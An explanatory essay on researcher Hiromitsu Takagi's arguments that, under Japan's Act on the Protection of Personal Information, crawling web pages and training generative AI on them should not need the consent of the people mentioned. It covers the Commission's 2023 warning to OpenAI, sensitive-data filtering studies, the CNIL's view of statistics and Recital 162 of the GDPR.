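# Hiromitsu Takagi on training generative AI with personal data under Japanese law

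## What did Japanese law require of someone training a model on web data, and who is Takagi?

Hiromitsu Takagi is a researcher at Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) who writes on the history and theory of data protection law. Since 2024 he has argued to the Japanese government that a company should be able to collect web pages and train a generative AI model on them without the consent of the people those pages mention. He criticises the Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI), Japan's general data protection law. The Diet, Japan's parliament, passed it in 2003, and it came fully into force in April 2005. Since 2016 a single authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (the Commission), has supervised how private businesses apply it.

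Takagi's argument concerns the Act as it stood before the July 2026 amendment. Watanabe (2026) writes in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* that the most disputed part of the amendment was an exemption from consent for producing statistics.

### Three categories of information

A developer who uses a crawler, a program that moves through websites and copies their pages, has to consider three legal categories. The definitions here follow Japanese Law Translation's official English version of the *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003).

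Article 2(1) defines personal information as information about a living individual that contains a name, a date of birth or other detail that can identify that specific person. Information also qualifies if one could easily combine it with other information to identify the person. It can take any form, including a document, a drawing or a sound recording. A football club's web page that names its goalkeeper, for example, contains personal information.

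Under Article 2(3), sensitive personal information is personal information about someone's race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record or having been the victim of a crime, plus some further items that the Cabinet sets by order. All of these carry a risk of "unjust discrimination, prejudice or other disadvantages". A news page that names a man convicted of fraud contains sensitive personal information.

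Under Article 16, when a business organises personal information so that it can be searched for particular people, the result is a personal information database, and the information in it is personal data. A shop's customer table is one example, because a clerk can type in a surname and get an address and a purchase history. The news page about the fraudster is not personal data, however much it could harm him, because nobody has organised it for looking people up. Takagi calls such material scattered information (散在情報).

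The Commission's secretariat wrote in *個人情報保護政策に係る検討の視点* (2025), a set of slides on the thinking behind the Act, that the rules for business start from the danger of handling data in databases. But the Act imposes its duties on any "business handling personal information", which Article 16(2) defines as anyone who uses a personal information database for business. Nearly every company with a customer list fits that definition. Several of the duties then cover all the personal information the company handles, whether or not it is in a database, including a goalkeeper's name on a web page its crawler has copied.

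### Which duties attach to which category

| What the business must do | Article | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Specify the purpose of use as far as possible, and keep to it unless the person consents | 17(1), 18(1) | Personal information |
| Promptly notify the person of that purpose or publish it, unless it has already done so | 21(1) | Personal information |
| Acquire nothing by deceit or other wrongful means | 20(1) | Personal information |
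| Get the person's consent before acquiring it | 20(2) | Sensitive personal information |
| Get the person's consent before giving it to a third party | 27(1) | Personal data |

A business needs no consent to acquire ordinary personal information. In *AI・機械学習と個人の権利*, a survey of copyright and data protection law, Kurita, a law professor at Nagoya University, explains what the Commission counts as acquiring. Copying information from a web page counts, and crawling it generally does too, but merely reading it does not.

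Crawling is not in itself a wrongful means of obtaining information. The standard examples of wrongful means are hidden filming and taking advantage of a child's poor judgement. The Commission adds downloads from the dark web, where whoever posted the information probably obtained it illegally. Kurita does not think it is automatically wrongful even to ignore robots.txt, the file in which a site's operator tells crawlers which parts to leave alone. The Act does not require the individual's consent, and the operator is often not the person the page is about. So crawling the football club's page poses little difficulty.

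Article 20(2) requires the fraudster's consent to acquire the sensitive information on his page, unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover acquisition under another law, and cases where someone's life, body or property needs protection and consent is hard to get. Academic research institutions may also acquire sensitive information for academic research. The main exception for web crawling is item 7 of Article 20(2), read with Article 57(1) and Article 6 of the Commission's rules. It covers certain published material, such as information the person has published himself or a news organisation has published for reporting.

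A developer may therefore copy the fraud story from a newspaper's site without the convicted man's consent. If a neighbour retells the story on a private blog, neither of those two grounds applies, and a developer who copies the blog needs the man's consent unless another exception applies. Kurita argues that a crawler will inevitably collect both kinds of material.

### Why a crawler cannot ask first

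A crawler requests a web address and receives a page. The developer can rarely tell from the address whether the page mentions somebody's illness, and has normally already copied the text by the time any program has checked it.

Having the text does not settle the question either. A hobby forum might contain the sentence "Sato from the Tuesday group has been in and out of hospital since spring." Whether it identifies a living person depends on what else is on the forum or easy to find elsewhere. Whether the publication exception applies depends on whether Sato wrote it. To get consent, the developer would have to find Sato. Kurita lists the same tasks in general terms (classify each item, identify the person, obtain consent) and concludes that the cost would be prohibitive for a corpus of the size language models need. The model's quality would also suffer, since training only on text from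 people who agreed would give it a skewed sample. Kurita does allow that accidental acquisition could become uncommon if filters at the point of collection were accurate enough.

### The warning to OpenAI

On 1 June 2023 the Commission warned two OpenAI companies over ChatGPT under Article 147, which covers guidance and advice to a particular business. It published a summary the next day in *生成 AI サービスの利用に関する注意喚起等について* (2023). The warning first restated Article 20(2), under which OpenAI was not to acquire sensitive personal information about ChatGPT's users or anyone else without prior consent, unless a statutory exception applied. It then set out four steps for OpenAI to take when collecting information for machine learning.

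1. In collecting, take the measures necessary to keep sensitive personal information out of the material.
2. As soon as possible after collection, take measures to reduce, as far as possible, any sensitive personal information that may have got in.
3. If some nonetheless comes to light, delete it or make the person unidentifiable, as soon as possible and before processing the material into a training data set.
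4. If the person concerned, the Commission or a similar body asks or instructs OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal information from a particular site or third party, comply unless there is a legitimate reason to refuse.

The Commission also asked that, when users had opted out of having their prompts used for training, OpenAI not handle sensitive information in those prompts without a legitimate reason. It further asked OpenAI to notify people of the purposes for which it uses personal information, or to publish those purposes, in Japanese. Kurita reads this second request as being about what users type into ChatGPT, but the Commission's wording expressly covers people who have never used the service.

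The second and third steps assume that sensitive information will be collected despite the first. The Act requires consent before a business acquires such information, and has no rule allowing the business to acquire it without consent and clean it up afterwards. As Kurita notes, a developer could follow all four steps and still have acquired the information unlawfully.

Lawyers have tried to close the gap. Takashi Nakazaki, whom Kurita cites, suggests that the Commission may have been hinting that it would not pursue companies that follow the four steps, but also remarks that "as soon as possible" gives other developers little guidance. Another reading relies on the Commission's view that a business has not acquired someone's medical details if a letter containing them arrives by mistake and the business discards it at once. Similarly, a developer that promptly deletes such details after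 a crawl might not be regarded as having acquired them.

The analogy is strained, because the recipient of a misdelivered letter did nothing to bring it there, whereas the developer sends out the crawler, and because the Commission did not insist on deletion in every case. Kurita still finds it useful as partial support for the four steps, and approves of the warning as a kind of soft law limited to what developers can actually do. According to Kurita, developers lack a statutory provision that makes compliance a defence.

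Along with the warning, the Commission published advice for everyone else. A business that enters personal data, such as a customer table, into a chatbot without the customers' consent may break the law if the provider uses the data for anything other than producing the answer. The Commission told businesses to check that the provider does not use such data for machine learning.

### Statistics and trained parameters

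The Commission was much more relaxed about the output of data processing. Kurita reports that the Commission, in its published questions and answers on the Act, does not require a business to specify the processing of personal information into statistics as a purpose of use, because a statistic no longer corresponds to any particular individual and so is not personal information.

Legal commentators have applied this to machine learning. Kurita follows them in holding that neither a training data set nor a model's trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model) are personal information, as long as they no longer correspond to specific individuals. A developer can then sell the model or send it abroad without the consent that Articles 27 and 28 would otherwise require. However, Masahiro Sogabe, a constitutional lawyer, has criticised the view that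 a developer need not state that making a training set is one of its purposes.

A table of average incomes by prefecture plainly meets that condition, but a folder of web pages with the names still in them does not. This is presumably why the Commission wanted OpenAI to remove sensitive information before it made the training set.

The rules therefore restricted the collection of training data more strictly than the finished model. A developer whose model contained no personal information might still have needed the consent of an unknown number of people to begin collecting. Similarly, a shop could compute statistics from its own customer table without listing that among its purposes, but if it wanted to give the records to another company to compute the same statistics on the combined data of ten shops, Article 27 in principle required every customer's consent.

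### Takagi and his submissions

Takagi approached these rules through their history. His main work is a series of articles in the Japanese journal 情報法制研究 titled "From personal information protection to personal data protection". Parts six to nine appeared in issues 12 to 16. He went back to the foreign literature from the late 1960s onwards, most of which, he says, Japanese scholars had never cited. It includes the 1973 report of a US government advisory committee on automated records, the books and papers of the British lawyer Paul Sieghart and the Norwegian scholar Jon Bing, and internal papers from the drafting of the 1980 privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whose headquarters gave him the papers. He concludes that data protection law exists to keep decisions about people sound when organisations base them on data, and that Japanese lawyers have misread it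 for fifty years as a right to control information about oneself.

He raised this with the government during the Commission's periodic review of the Act. His first submission, *個人情報保護法3年ごと見直し令和6年に対する意見* (Takagi, 2024), is listed on the government's data portal. It is dated 12 June 2024 and gives his post as 主任研究員, a senior research position at AIST. In it he objected that the Act over-regulated both data use in general and generative AI. On 16 October the Commission published a paper that opened the system's basic premises to discussion, and on 21 November he replied with the theory behind his objection. He presented the whole argument to a government study group on data use on 21 January 2025. His slides, *データ利活用に対する個人情報保護法の支障と解消* (Takagi, 2025), are the most compact statement of his position.

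By then, others shared his conclusion about training. The Commission's secretariat had heard 11 experts, including Takagi, and 17 business, consumer and other organisations. In its slides of the same day, it reported that most of the comments on generative AI were that individuals need not be involved in training, on the understanding that the resulting parameters contain no personal information. Some of those heard disagreed and wanted people to have a say over the use of their information for AI training.

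Takagi's position was so convenient for industry that it invited suspicion, especially because he was known as a critic of industry. In 2013 the railway company JR East faced a public outcry for giving Hitachi travel records from its Suica fare cards with the names removed, and Takagi was among the prominent objectors. One of the January slides includes the question of whether he and his colleagues have gone over to the business side. He answers that their view has been the same from the start. He says they never objected to turning records into statistics and always criticised the idea that personal information belongs to the person it describes. He objected in the Suica case to the practice of treating records as no longer personal once the names were removed, which put them beyond any legal control. He considered the statistical purpose acceptable, and says he already saw the rule requiring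 consent for sharing data with third parties as the obstacle to pursuing it lawfully.

This is Takagi's own account, but he gives dates. He lists proposals on the reuse of medical data from 2016 onwards, including one to a committee of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party in February 2020 and one to a working group of the government's regulatory reform council on 7 November 2022, three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposals concerned patients' records, not web text. They show that he held the view about statistics before generative AI made it commercially valuable, but not that he had already applied it to crawling.

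## Why does Takagi think collecting web pages for training should not need consent?

Takagi's case for crawling rests on a claim about what data protection law is for. Takagi's slides of January 2025 do not number the steps, but the argument runs as follows:

1. Data protection law exists to keep decisions appropriate when an organisation evaluates people from data and treats them differently as a result.
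2. It should therefore govern data that somebody has arranged, or sets out to arrange, for processing people systematically.
3. A developer who crawls the web for training material does not arrange the names, sentences and pictures in it that way.
4. So the crawled material falls outside the law's proper scope, and the developer should not need the consent of the people it mentions.

Most of the disagreement is about the purpose of the law, and so is most of Takagi's evidence.

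### Three layers of protected interest

Article 1 of the APPI aims to protect the rights and interests of individuals. Takagi takes this to mean that the law protects information only so far as doing so helps people. He traces the term "data protection" to the German *Datenschutz* of the 1970s, which meant protecting people from the processing of data. German had a separate word, *Datensicherheit*, for keeping data safe. Takagi sorts the interests at stake into three layers.

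The core interest is in appropriate decisions. Takagi uses "decision" to mean evaluating a person from data and then treating them differently from others in a way that affects them. An appropriate decision uses only data that is relevant to its purpose and, as far as that purpose requires, accurate, complete and up to date. The formula or criteria must also be sound.

The instrumental interests are people's rights to see their data, correct it and stop its use. A bank customer is more likely than the bank to notice that her file contains somebody else's unpaid loan, so the law lets her see it. These rights serve the core interest, though Takagi accepts that they have become established in their own right.

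The same rules happen to serve secondary interests, such as keeping secrets, refusing direct mail, reading one's own medical notes or school reports, and keeping others out of one's private life. Takagi does not dismiss these interests, but he denies that they determine which data the law should cover.

Limits on purpose and sharing are precautions to protect the core interest. Data that suits one decision may not suit another. For example, an address good enough for delivering a sofa may be a poor basis for setting an insurance premium. The law therefore restricts reuse. It also restricts sharing, because nobody knows what decisions the recipient will use the data to make, and requires security, because a leak would defeat the restriction on sharing. Takagi concludes that people have no independent right to prevent reuse of their data, or to prevent it from being shared without their consent.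 These limits are unnecessary if the law guarantees in some other way that nobody will use the data to make decisions about them.

### Relevance and the lender

Takagi's main example is a lender that uses the playback history from a customer's music player to infer which genre he likes, then sets his credit limit based on that genre. Takagi objects that neither the genre nor the playback history is relevant to creditworthiness.

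The lender might answer that its records show jazz fans repaying more reliably than metal fans. Takagi says this would not make musical taste relevant, because data can be useful for a purpose without being relevant to it. He borrows the UK data protection regulator's wording, which says relevant data has "a rational link" to the purpose. Income has such a link to repayment because people repay loans out of income, but musical taste has none, even if it predicts repayment well.

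Takagi models this on equality before the law. A legislature may treat groups differently if the trait that separates them is relevant to a legitimate aim. Takagi thinks an organisation that sorts people by computer has a similar kind of power, so he holds it to the same standard. "Discrimination" in this sense is a decision based on irrelevant data, whether or not hostility is involved.

The test is clear for music but much less clear elsewhere. For example, a postcode might have a rational link to the risk of car theft or merely correlate with it, and the slides give no method for deciding such cases.

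### The historical evidence

The 1973 US report for the Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) is best known for five principles of fair information practice, but Takagi emphasises its more detailed safeguards. One required organisations to keep data accurate, complete, timely and pertinent enough to ensure fair decisions about people's rights, opportunities and benefits. The US Privacy Act of 1974 changed "pertinent" to "relevant". The five principles omit this requirement, which Takagi thinks is why later readers missed it. The report also warned against "statistical stereotyping", the assumption that each member of a group will behave as the statistics predict for the group.

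Jon Bing, a member of Norway's delegation to the OECD talks, defined data protection as protecting people's interests when others use their data in decisions that may affect them. The OECD Guidelines of 1980 then required personal data to be "relevant to the purposes for which they are to be used". According to Takagi, the Japanese organisation JIPDEC mistranslated this as a duty to use data within the scope of its purpose. The APPI has no relevance requirement.

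This is good evidence that decisions were a central concern of the people who designed these laws, and that Japan lost sight of it, but weaker evidence that the other concerns were secondary. That ranking appears to be largely Takagi's own. One of the five principles in HEW's report is that people must be able to prevent reuse of their information without their consent, though Takagi can call this a precaution. A US commission that reported in 1977 put minimising intrusiveness alongside fairness, and expected that people might come to object to the collection of some facts as "nobody's business but his own". Bing himself counted confidentiality among the interests.

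### Harm from use, not from type

During the drafting of the OECD Guidelines, France and others wanted special rules for especially sensitive data. The US delegation repeatedly answered that the need to protect information depends on why and how it is used, not on its nature. The Guidelines contain no special categories of data.

Takagi agrees with the Americans. A lender can treat someone unfairly by using information as harmless as their musical taste, whereas a fraud conviction is clearly relevant to whether a bank should let someone handle cash. He therefore wants the law to cover every kind of information once someone has organized it for processing people, and he sees no point in a consent rule that depends on what a sentence is about.

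In a note in *CNIL's Misunderstanding of "Statistical Purposes" under the GDPR* (2026), Takagi calls special categories of personal data unnecessary in European law as well. (The GDPR is the EU's general data protection law, and the CNIL is France's data protection authority.) He says the GDPR's restrictions on such data kept developers from using it to check their models for bias, so the EU had to add an exception in its AI Act. He argues that a relevance rule would have dealt with unfairness directly.

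The European Commission considered this view in its 1990 proposal for a data protection directive. It accepted that context generally determines whether privacy is at risk, but kept special categories because member states broadly agreed that some data is dangerous in any context. There is some truth in this, because a man whose neighbours learn that he has HIV may suffer badly even if no organisation has decided anything about him. Takagi would class the man's interest as confidentiality, which he thinks data protection law protects only in part.

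### Why crawled text falls outside

Takagi reads "data processing" in a technical sense. A 1974 international standard defined it as "the systematic performance of operations upon data", and the first draft of the OECD Guidelines, from October 1978, referred to that standard. Typing a letter on a word processor is not data processing in this sense, even though it involves a computer. European regulators read their law more broadly. The CNIL, for example, expects developers who train models on personal data to have a legal basis for doing so.

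Takagi gives two examples of scattered information that the rules should not cover: faces that a self-driving car's sensors pick up, and the strings and images in web content crawled to train generative AI. He thinks the rules should apply once someone sets out to process such material systematically. They would therefore apply from the start to a company that crawls news sites to compile a list of convicted people for landlords, but not to a developer that crawls the same pages to train a language model.

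Takagi describes this starting point as a matter of policy, so the history does not settle it. A crawled corpus is also less scattered than the web it came from, because it sits on one company's disks, where any employee with access can search for a surname. Takagi has to answer that nobody has arranged the corpus by person or plans to use it to make decisions about individuals. The case for exemption therefore depends on the developer's intentions and on some rule that holds the developer to them.

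### What the APPI already permits

Takagi thinks the law should exempt crawled text, but Article 20(2) as written requires consent for sensitive personal *information*, whether or not it is also personal *data*. This is the rule that causes crawlers the most trouble.

Takagi seems well aware of this. He says in the slides that the Act's limits on acquiring sensitive information are stricter than the GDPR's. He also says that Japan's 1988 law for government bodies followed the OECD approach, but that the drafters of the 2003 Act went wrong. They still tied some duties to databases, which he says barely preserved the original idea. The slides contain no reading of Article 20(2) that would exempt a crawler.

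Japanese copyright law lets developers train on works when the purpose is not to enjoy them. In a passage of his June 2024 opinion quoted on his blog, Takagi compares this to using personal information without processing it as personal data. He concludes that using personal information as training input does not in itself harm anyone's rights and interests. But a harmless act can still be unlawful, and when he wrote, the APPI had no express exception like the one in copyright law.

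The treatment of search engines is a better argument that current law is more lenient than its wording. According to a critique Takagi published on the same blog, search engine crawlers have long copied pages about illnesses and convictions, and the Commission has never treated that as a problem. But the Commission's 2023 warning to OpenAI shows that developers of language models could not count on the same tolerance.

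### Can developers filter the material instead?

The consent rule would matter much less if a program could reliably remove sensitive information. Three researchers at Waseda University and Japan's National Institute of Informatics have tried to build one.

In *大規模言語モデルの事前学習用コーパスにおける要配慮個人情報の検出*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2025) searched 2.61 million Japanese web documents for sensitive personal information. A name recogniser found people's names in 1.06 million of them. Two small language models and then GPT-4o, with some checking by hand, narrowed these to 1,087 documents judged to contain sensitive personal information, or about one in 2,400 of the original set. That is a rough minimum, since a document had to pass all three models to be counted.

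Running language models on a corpus of trillions of words is slow and expensive, so the researchers used the results to train faster classifiers for medical history, crime and disability. They then manually checked 100 of the documents each classifier flagged. Between 5% and 35% contained sensitive personal information, depending on the classifier. Most of the rest were on a related topic, such as medicine or disability services, but revealed nothing sensitive about an identifiable person.

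In *大規模コーパスにおける要配慮個人情報検出の精度向上*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) had 10,000 documents labelled by hand, including many of these near misses. They flagged a document if either of two classifiers did. In cross-validation, which tests a classifier on labelled documents held back from its training, the pair caught 95% of the sensitive documents (recall 0.951), and 64% of the documents it flagged were sensitive (precision 0.637). On the real corpus, only 23 of 100 flagged documents were sensitive. Sensitive documents made up more than four in ten of the labelled set but are rare on the web, so false alarms outnumber the correct flags.

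A developer using this filter would throw out about three harmless documents for every sensitive one, unless a slower model then checked the flagged documents, as the researchers suggest. Some sensitive documents would still get through. Of 3,000 documents that the small language models had passed as clean, 42 contained sensitive information, a rate of 14,000 per million. Newer models would presumably do better.

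Filtering can do roughly what the Commission asked of OpenAI, but it cannot satisfy Article 20(2), because it works on pages the developer has already copied. Building the filter also produces a hand-labelled set that links people to 10,146 passages about their illnesses, convictions, beliefs and so on, which is much closer to a database of sensitive information than the raw pages were. This supports Takagi's complaint that the rule is impractical, though the rule may still protect something important.

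### The objection from control

Takagi's main rivals hold that the law's purpose should be to protect people's control over their own information. Four civil society groups made versions of this argument to the Commission's secretariat on 29 November 2024, as recorded in its summary, *事務局ヒアリング 議事概要* (2024). Shodanren, a federation of consumer groups, called the individual the original owner of personal information. An association of consumer advisers did not want to stop developers from collecting data, but wanted anyone acquiring sensitive information to explain who was acquiring it, where and for what purpose, and to get consent except in rare cases. MyDataJapan, which promotes tools for managing one's own data, argued that some losses of privacy cannot be repaired afterwards, so people need to control the risk in advance.

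The secretariat replied that the Act is not based on the idea that information belongs to the person it describes, or that people should manage all data about themselves. Takagi goes further, quoting another consumer group that, when asked what harm it had in mind, answered that being unable to choose was the harm. He thinks consumers should instead demand the right to refuse decisions based on irrelevant data. He says requests for consent only make people anxious, because they wonder whether the button is a trap and whether pressing it makes the consequences their fault. He calls MyDataJapan's position the logic of the strong, because ordinary consumers cannot judge the risks however much a company discloses.

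The lawyer Ryoji Mori had argued that individual involvement is an important part of handling personal data properly, not just a means to it. Takagi accepts this for access, correction and stopping use, but not for consent. Because individuals can monitor only some of how their data is handled, he also wants the Commission to enforce data quality.

Takagi has the stronger argument on crawling. Nobody can explain anything to the millions of strangers mentioned on web pages, and a consent rule that nobody can follow gives those strangers no control. He is less fair when he suggests that consumer groups cannot identify harms other than leaks. Shodanren and MyDataJapan both cited the scandal over scores predicting how likely job-hunting students were to turn down offers. That case fits his theory very well because it involved evaluating individuals.

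MyDataJapan's other example is harder for Takagi. An insurer predicts that an applicant has a 90% chance of having cancer and refuses to sell her cancer insurance. MyDataJapan considers this plainly unacceptable. But the likelihood of cancer is obviously relevant to the risk an insurer takes on, so if the prediction is accurate, a relevance requirement does not protect her. The two theories therefore disagree about the outcome in this case, as well as the reasons.

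### The objection that scraping is itself a harm

The American law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog object to the collection itself. *The Great Scrape* (2025) argues that scraping, the automated extraction of data from websites, violates nearly all the main principles of privacy law, including consent, transparency and limits on the purposes for which data is used. Solove and Hartzog reject the idea that anyone may freely take information because it is public. The US Supreme Court has recognised a privacy interest in the "practical obscurity" of some public records, and scraping makes such facts easy to gather in bulk. They also reject a total ban, which would damage web search, journalism and research. They want the law to treat scraping personal data as surveillance, to require a legitimate basis for it, and to favour scraping in the public interest.

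Takagi replied on his blog on 28 January 2026, mostly with text written by Anthropic's AI model Claude. He gave Claude his three submissions to the Commission, asked it to assess the article, and posted the conversation. In his own introduction, he complains that the article lumps ChatGPT together with Clearview AI, a company that scraped more than three billion images to build a facial recognition system.

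Claude's critique develops that complaint. It distinguishes crawling, which copies pages to index them or train on them, from scraping, which extracts particular items to build a database. It objects that the article lists privacy principles side by side and counts violations regardless of what each principle is for. It adds that the article's borrowed definition of surveillance includes a purpose of influencing or managing people, which training need not have. It also calls "public interest" vague, whereas one can ask of any project whether it uses data to make decisions about individuals.

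The distinction between Clearview and ChatGPT is a good one, and the article's own sources support it. The article quotes a definition of scraping as turning unstructured web data into structured data for a database or spreadsheet. That definition fits a face search engine, which Takagi's rules would cover in full, much better than it fits a collection of text for training a language model.

The reply is weaker on obscurity. Under Claude's critique, public information can deserve protection, but only when somebody uses it to evaluate people or make decisions about them. Solove and Hartzog also worry about harassment. A rule that data must be relevant to a decision would not stop a stalker who finds a woman's new address in scraped data, because he is not assessing her for credit or a job.

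## Why does Takagi count training a model as statistics and not as a decision about people?

Takagi's case for crawling concerns text that nobody has arranged by person. It does not cover a bank that wants to train a model on its customer table, which is personal data from the start, or explain what happens to the names in a crawled page once training begins. For these questions, Takagi has a second argument, that training turns records about individuals into general knowledge, as statistics does, without anyone making a decision about those individuals.

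### The creation stage and the application stage

Takagi divides the use of data in machine learning into two stages. In the creation stage, a developer uses data about many people to produce a model's parameters. In the application stage, somebody uses the finished model to make or support a decision about a particular person. He wants the law to treat creation as statistical processing and to apply its main requirement, that data be relevant to the decision, at the application stage.

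He had made the same distinction in medicine. In his January 2025 slides, he treats secondary use of health records as aggregation, on the understanding that nobody uses the records to make decisions about the patients. When a doctor later applies the resulting knowledge to a patient, Takagi calls that primary use. It is an ordinary decision about that patient, and the ban on using the records for decisions does not prevent it.

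Takagi would lift several duties for data that an organisation only aggregates. The organisation would not have to treat aggregation as a new purpose, answer requests for access or correction, or meet data quality standards, since errors would only make its own statistics less accurate. It would still have to keep the data secure, and the law would still have to guarantee that nobody used the data for decisions.

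### The 1997 memorandum

In a blog post of 19 April 2025, Takagi announced that he had found the reason for this leniency stated in Recommendation No. R (97) 18 of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. He presented the post as the summing-up of twelve years. The recommendation deals with personal data used for statistics, and Takagi's essay of February 2026 relies on three paragraphs of its explanatory memorandum.

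Paragraph 13 distinguishes general decisions, such as laws, scales of assessment and vaccination campaigns, from individual decisions, such as admission, taxation and benefits. Officials may use personal data collected for statistics to make general decisions but not individual ones. General decisions will still suit some people better than others, but there must be "no connection" between supplying information for the statistics and being the subject of an individual decision.

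Suppose a statistics office surveys household incomes. Parliament may use the results to set a new scale of child benefit, even if Ms Tanaka, who answered the survey, gets less under it. But the benefits office may not look up her survey answers and cut her payment because of them.

Paragraph 12 describes statistics as an intermediate purpose whose results serve other purposes and always concern "mass phenomena". Under paragraph 29, the threat to the people in the data is that somebody might divert their data to non-statistical purposes, not the statistical processing itself.

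This supports Takagi on the training data. It is less clear about the trained model, because none of the three paragraphs deals directly with applying a statistical result to one person. The best analogy for a trained model is a scale of assessment, a general rule that officials then apply to people one at a time. However, paragraph 12 says that statistical information cannot have "direct or individualised consequences for individuals". A census table fits that description much better than a model whose only purpose is to sort loan applicants.

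The French and Japanese versions of the essay make the memorandum look more helpful than it is. Both begin their quotation of paragraph 13 with a sentence that is missing from the English text. According to that sentence, statistical results may be used for both general and individual decisions, which is the point in dispute.

The error probably comes from how Takagi produced the essay. He used ChatGPT for research and criticism, had Claude write the text in three languages, and published an abridged record of the conversations. In that record, he notices that the English draft misquotes the start of paragraph 13 and asks for a correction. The main arguments are his own, since they appear in his prompts. The models' frequent approval is worth little as a second opinion, because he had told them his view and that he wanted to refute the other side.

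### From an average to a neural network

The essay's simplest example of a statistic is an average. Suppose five people earn 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 million yen, an average of 5 million. A sixth person, who earns 4 million, applies for a loan. The lender compares his income with the average and gives him a lower credit limit.

To do this the lender needs only the average and the applicant's income, not what any of the five earns. If all five had earned 5 million, the average and the decision would have been the same. The five do have some influence on the decision. If the person on 7 million had earned 2 million, the average would have been 4 million and the applicant would not have fallen below it. But the lender has not evaluated any of the five. Any complaint the applicant has is about how the lender used his own income.

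The same holds for a regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with another. Suppose the five people repaid 200,000, 400,000, 500,000, 600,000 and 800,000 yen of debt last year, in order of income. The straight line that fits best, by the usual method of least squares, is

repayment = 0.14 × income − 200,000 yen.

Fitting the line reduced ten figures to two coefficients. For the applicant, the line predicts 0.14 × 4,000,000 − 200,000 = 360,000 yen. The lender again supplies the applicant's income and none of the original ten figures.

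Takagi extends this to decision trees, which produce rules for splitting people into groups, and to neural networks, which produce tables of weights. In his view, they all extract aggregate patterns from individual records and differ only in complexity. If a regression on personal data counts as statistics, he sees no principled reason to exclude a neural network trained on the same data.

This is persuasive for a credit-scoring network. But the essay goes too far in calling a bank's comparison of an applicant with a published average a general decision. The memorandum lists "admission or exclusion" among individual decisions, and refusing a loan looks much like exclusion. It would be more accurate to say that the bank makes a general decision when it sets the cut-off and an individual one when it refuses the applicant because of his own income. Takagi already distinguishes secondary from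 primary use of medical data in this way.

### Sogabe: people use models to evaluate people

Masahiro Sogabe raised his doubt in November 2023, in a comment on an article by a lawyer named Nakai in the legal journal *NBL*. Nakai had argued that the Commission's leniency about statistics also covers trained parameters, so a business need not state that it uses personal data to make them. Sogabe found this persuasive but saw a possible difference. People may use trained parameters to profile and evaluate individuals, though not necessarily those in the training data, while statistics need not be used this way. He thought this indirect effect might matter, especially for fairness, if the law exists to prevent disadvantage to individuals.

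Takagi finds this strange, because people use averages to evaluate each other all the time. He thinks Sogabe has overlooked that using parameters to evaluate someone also requires data about that person, like the sixth income above. The law can require that data to be relevant and accurate.

That answers the claim that models differ from statistics, but it doesn't fully answer the worry about fairness. Suppose an employer trains a model on twenty years of its own hiring, during which it undervalued women's experience. The model may use only relevant and accurate items from a new applicant's CV and still weight them unfairly. Takagi's wider theory covers this case because it also requires a sound formula, but the essay relies almost entirely on relevance.

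He keeps to the distinction even when the developer's aim is bad. As an example of improper use of data, a 2022 report by the Commission's secretariat described training an AI system on pseudonymised records to help somebody discriminate unlawfully. Takagi says this approach is wrong and needs correcting, because the rule should apply to the data used when evaluating people. He is right that the system would learn the same thing from records with or without names. But if a developer is openly building a tool for unlawful discrimination, it is hard to see why the authority should have to wait until the tool has been used against someone.

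### The CNIL: aggregates "for themselves"

According to the CNIL's guidance of April 2024, processing counts as statistical under the GDPR only if its sole aim is to produce aggregated data "for themselves". An organisation may calculate, publish or share the results, but its purpose may not be to take "subsequent decisions, individual or collective". The CNIL concludes that using statistical techniques to train a model doesn't qualify, because the techniques are a means to that end.

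The classification matters because the GDPR presumes that reusing data for statistics is compatible with the original purpose of collection. Takagi also objected to the CNIL's view because Japan was about to relax its own consent rules on the ground that training is like statistics, and he feared that the view could affect the EU's finding that Japanese law protects data adequately.

Takagi's main reply is that the CNIL's test would exclude almost all statistics, because they are produced for some further use. Governments take a census to plan infrastructure, and insurers analyse claims to set premiums. The guidance cannot be read as banning only immediate action, since it uses the word "subsequent".

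This works well against the wording of April 2024, but the CNIL has been less rigid in practice. In March 2025 it published recommendations on a project by the Paris transport operator RATP to measure passenger flows. In a passage that Claude quotes in the published conversation, the CNIL accepts that some of the planned sensor uses could be statistical, because they aimed to produce and use anonymous statistics and their consequences did not directly target the travellers whose data RATP had collected. Takagi's essay leaves out this reasoning, which is close to his own test.

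The essay discusses three uses that the CNIL would not call statistical: sending an instant alert when a crowd gets too dense, showing an advert as somebody walks past, and closing an entrance when numbers reach a limit. It calls all three well chosen. In his prompts, Takagi had doubted the first and third, because closing a full station treats nobody differently on the basis of their data. His doubt seems to me a correct reading of his theory, but the finished essay omits it.

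Takagi also replies that the CNIL's restriction protects nobody. A developer who cannot claim a statistical purpose can train the same model on another legal basis, such as legitimate interest, and anyone can then apply the model in the same way. He concludes that only the paperwork changes. He understates the difference, because legitimate interest requires the developer to weigh its own interests against those of the people in the data, which can change what it collects or keeps.

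He also rejects the words "or collective". He treats a decision about a group as a set of decisions about individuals, each based on that person's membership in the group. When an insurer charges everyone in a postcode more, each customer can ask whether their address is relevant to the risk. Stopping the insurer from calculating the figures would be the wrong remedy.

### How Recital 162 changed the rule

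Takagi traces the CNIL's position to a change in EU wording. Recital 29 of the EU's 1995 data protection directive called for member states to provide safeguards against using "the data" to support decisions about particular individuals. He takes "the data" to mean the data used to produce the statistics. Recital 162 of the GDPR extends the restriction to "this result or the personal data", so, read literally, it rules out using even the aggregate result to support a decision about a particular person.

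The recital also changed from a requirement into an explanation, beginning "the statistical purpose implies that". Takagi suggests that the GDPR did not need the requirement because it applies directly and has its own article on statistics, whereas the directive had to tell member states what to put in their own laws. The European Commission's 2012 proposal therefore contained no such recital. He finds that the new wording was absent from a Council text of 20 November 2015 but appeared in the compromise of 15 December. He guesses that the Council added it to justify the lenient treatment of statistics to those who wanted stronger protection. Because a justification may mention more than is strictly necessary, he thinks the CNIL was wrong to treat the recital as a definition.

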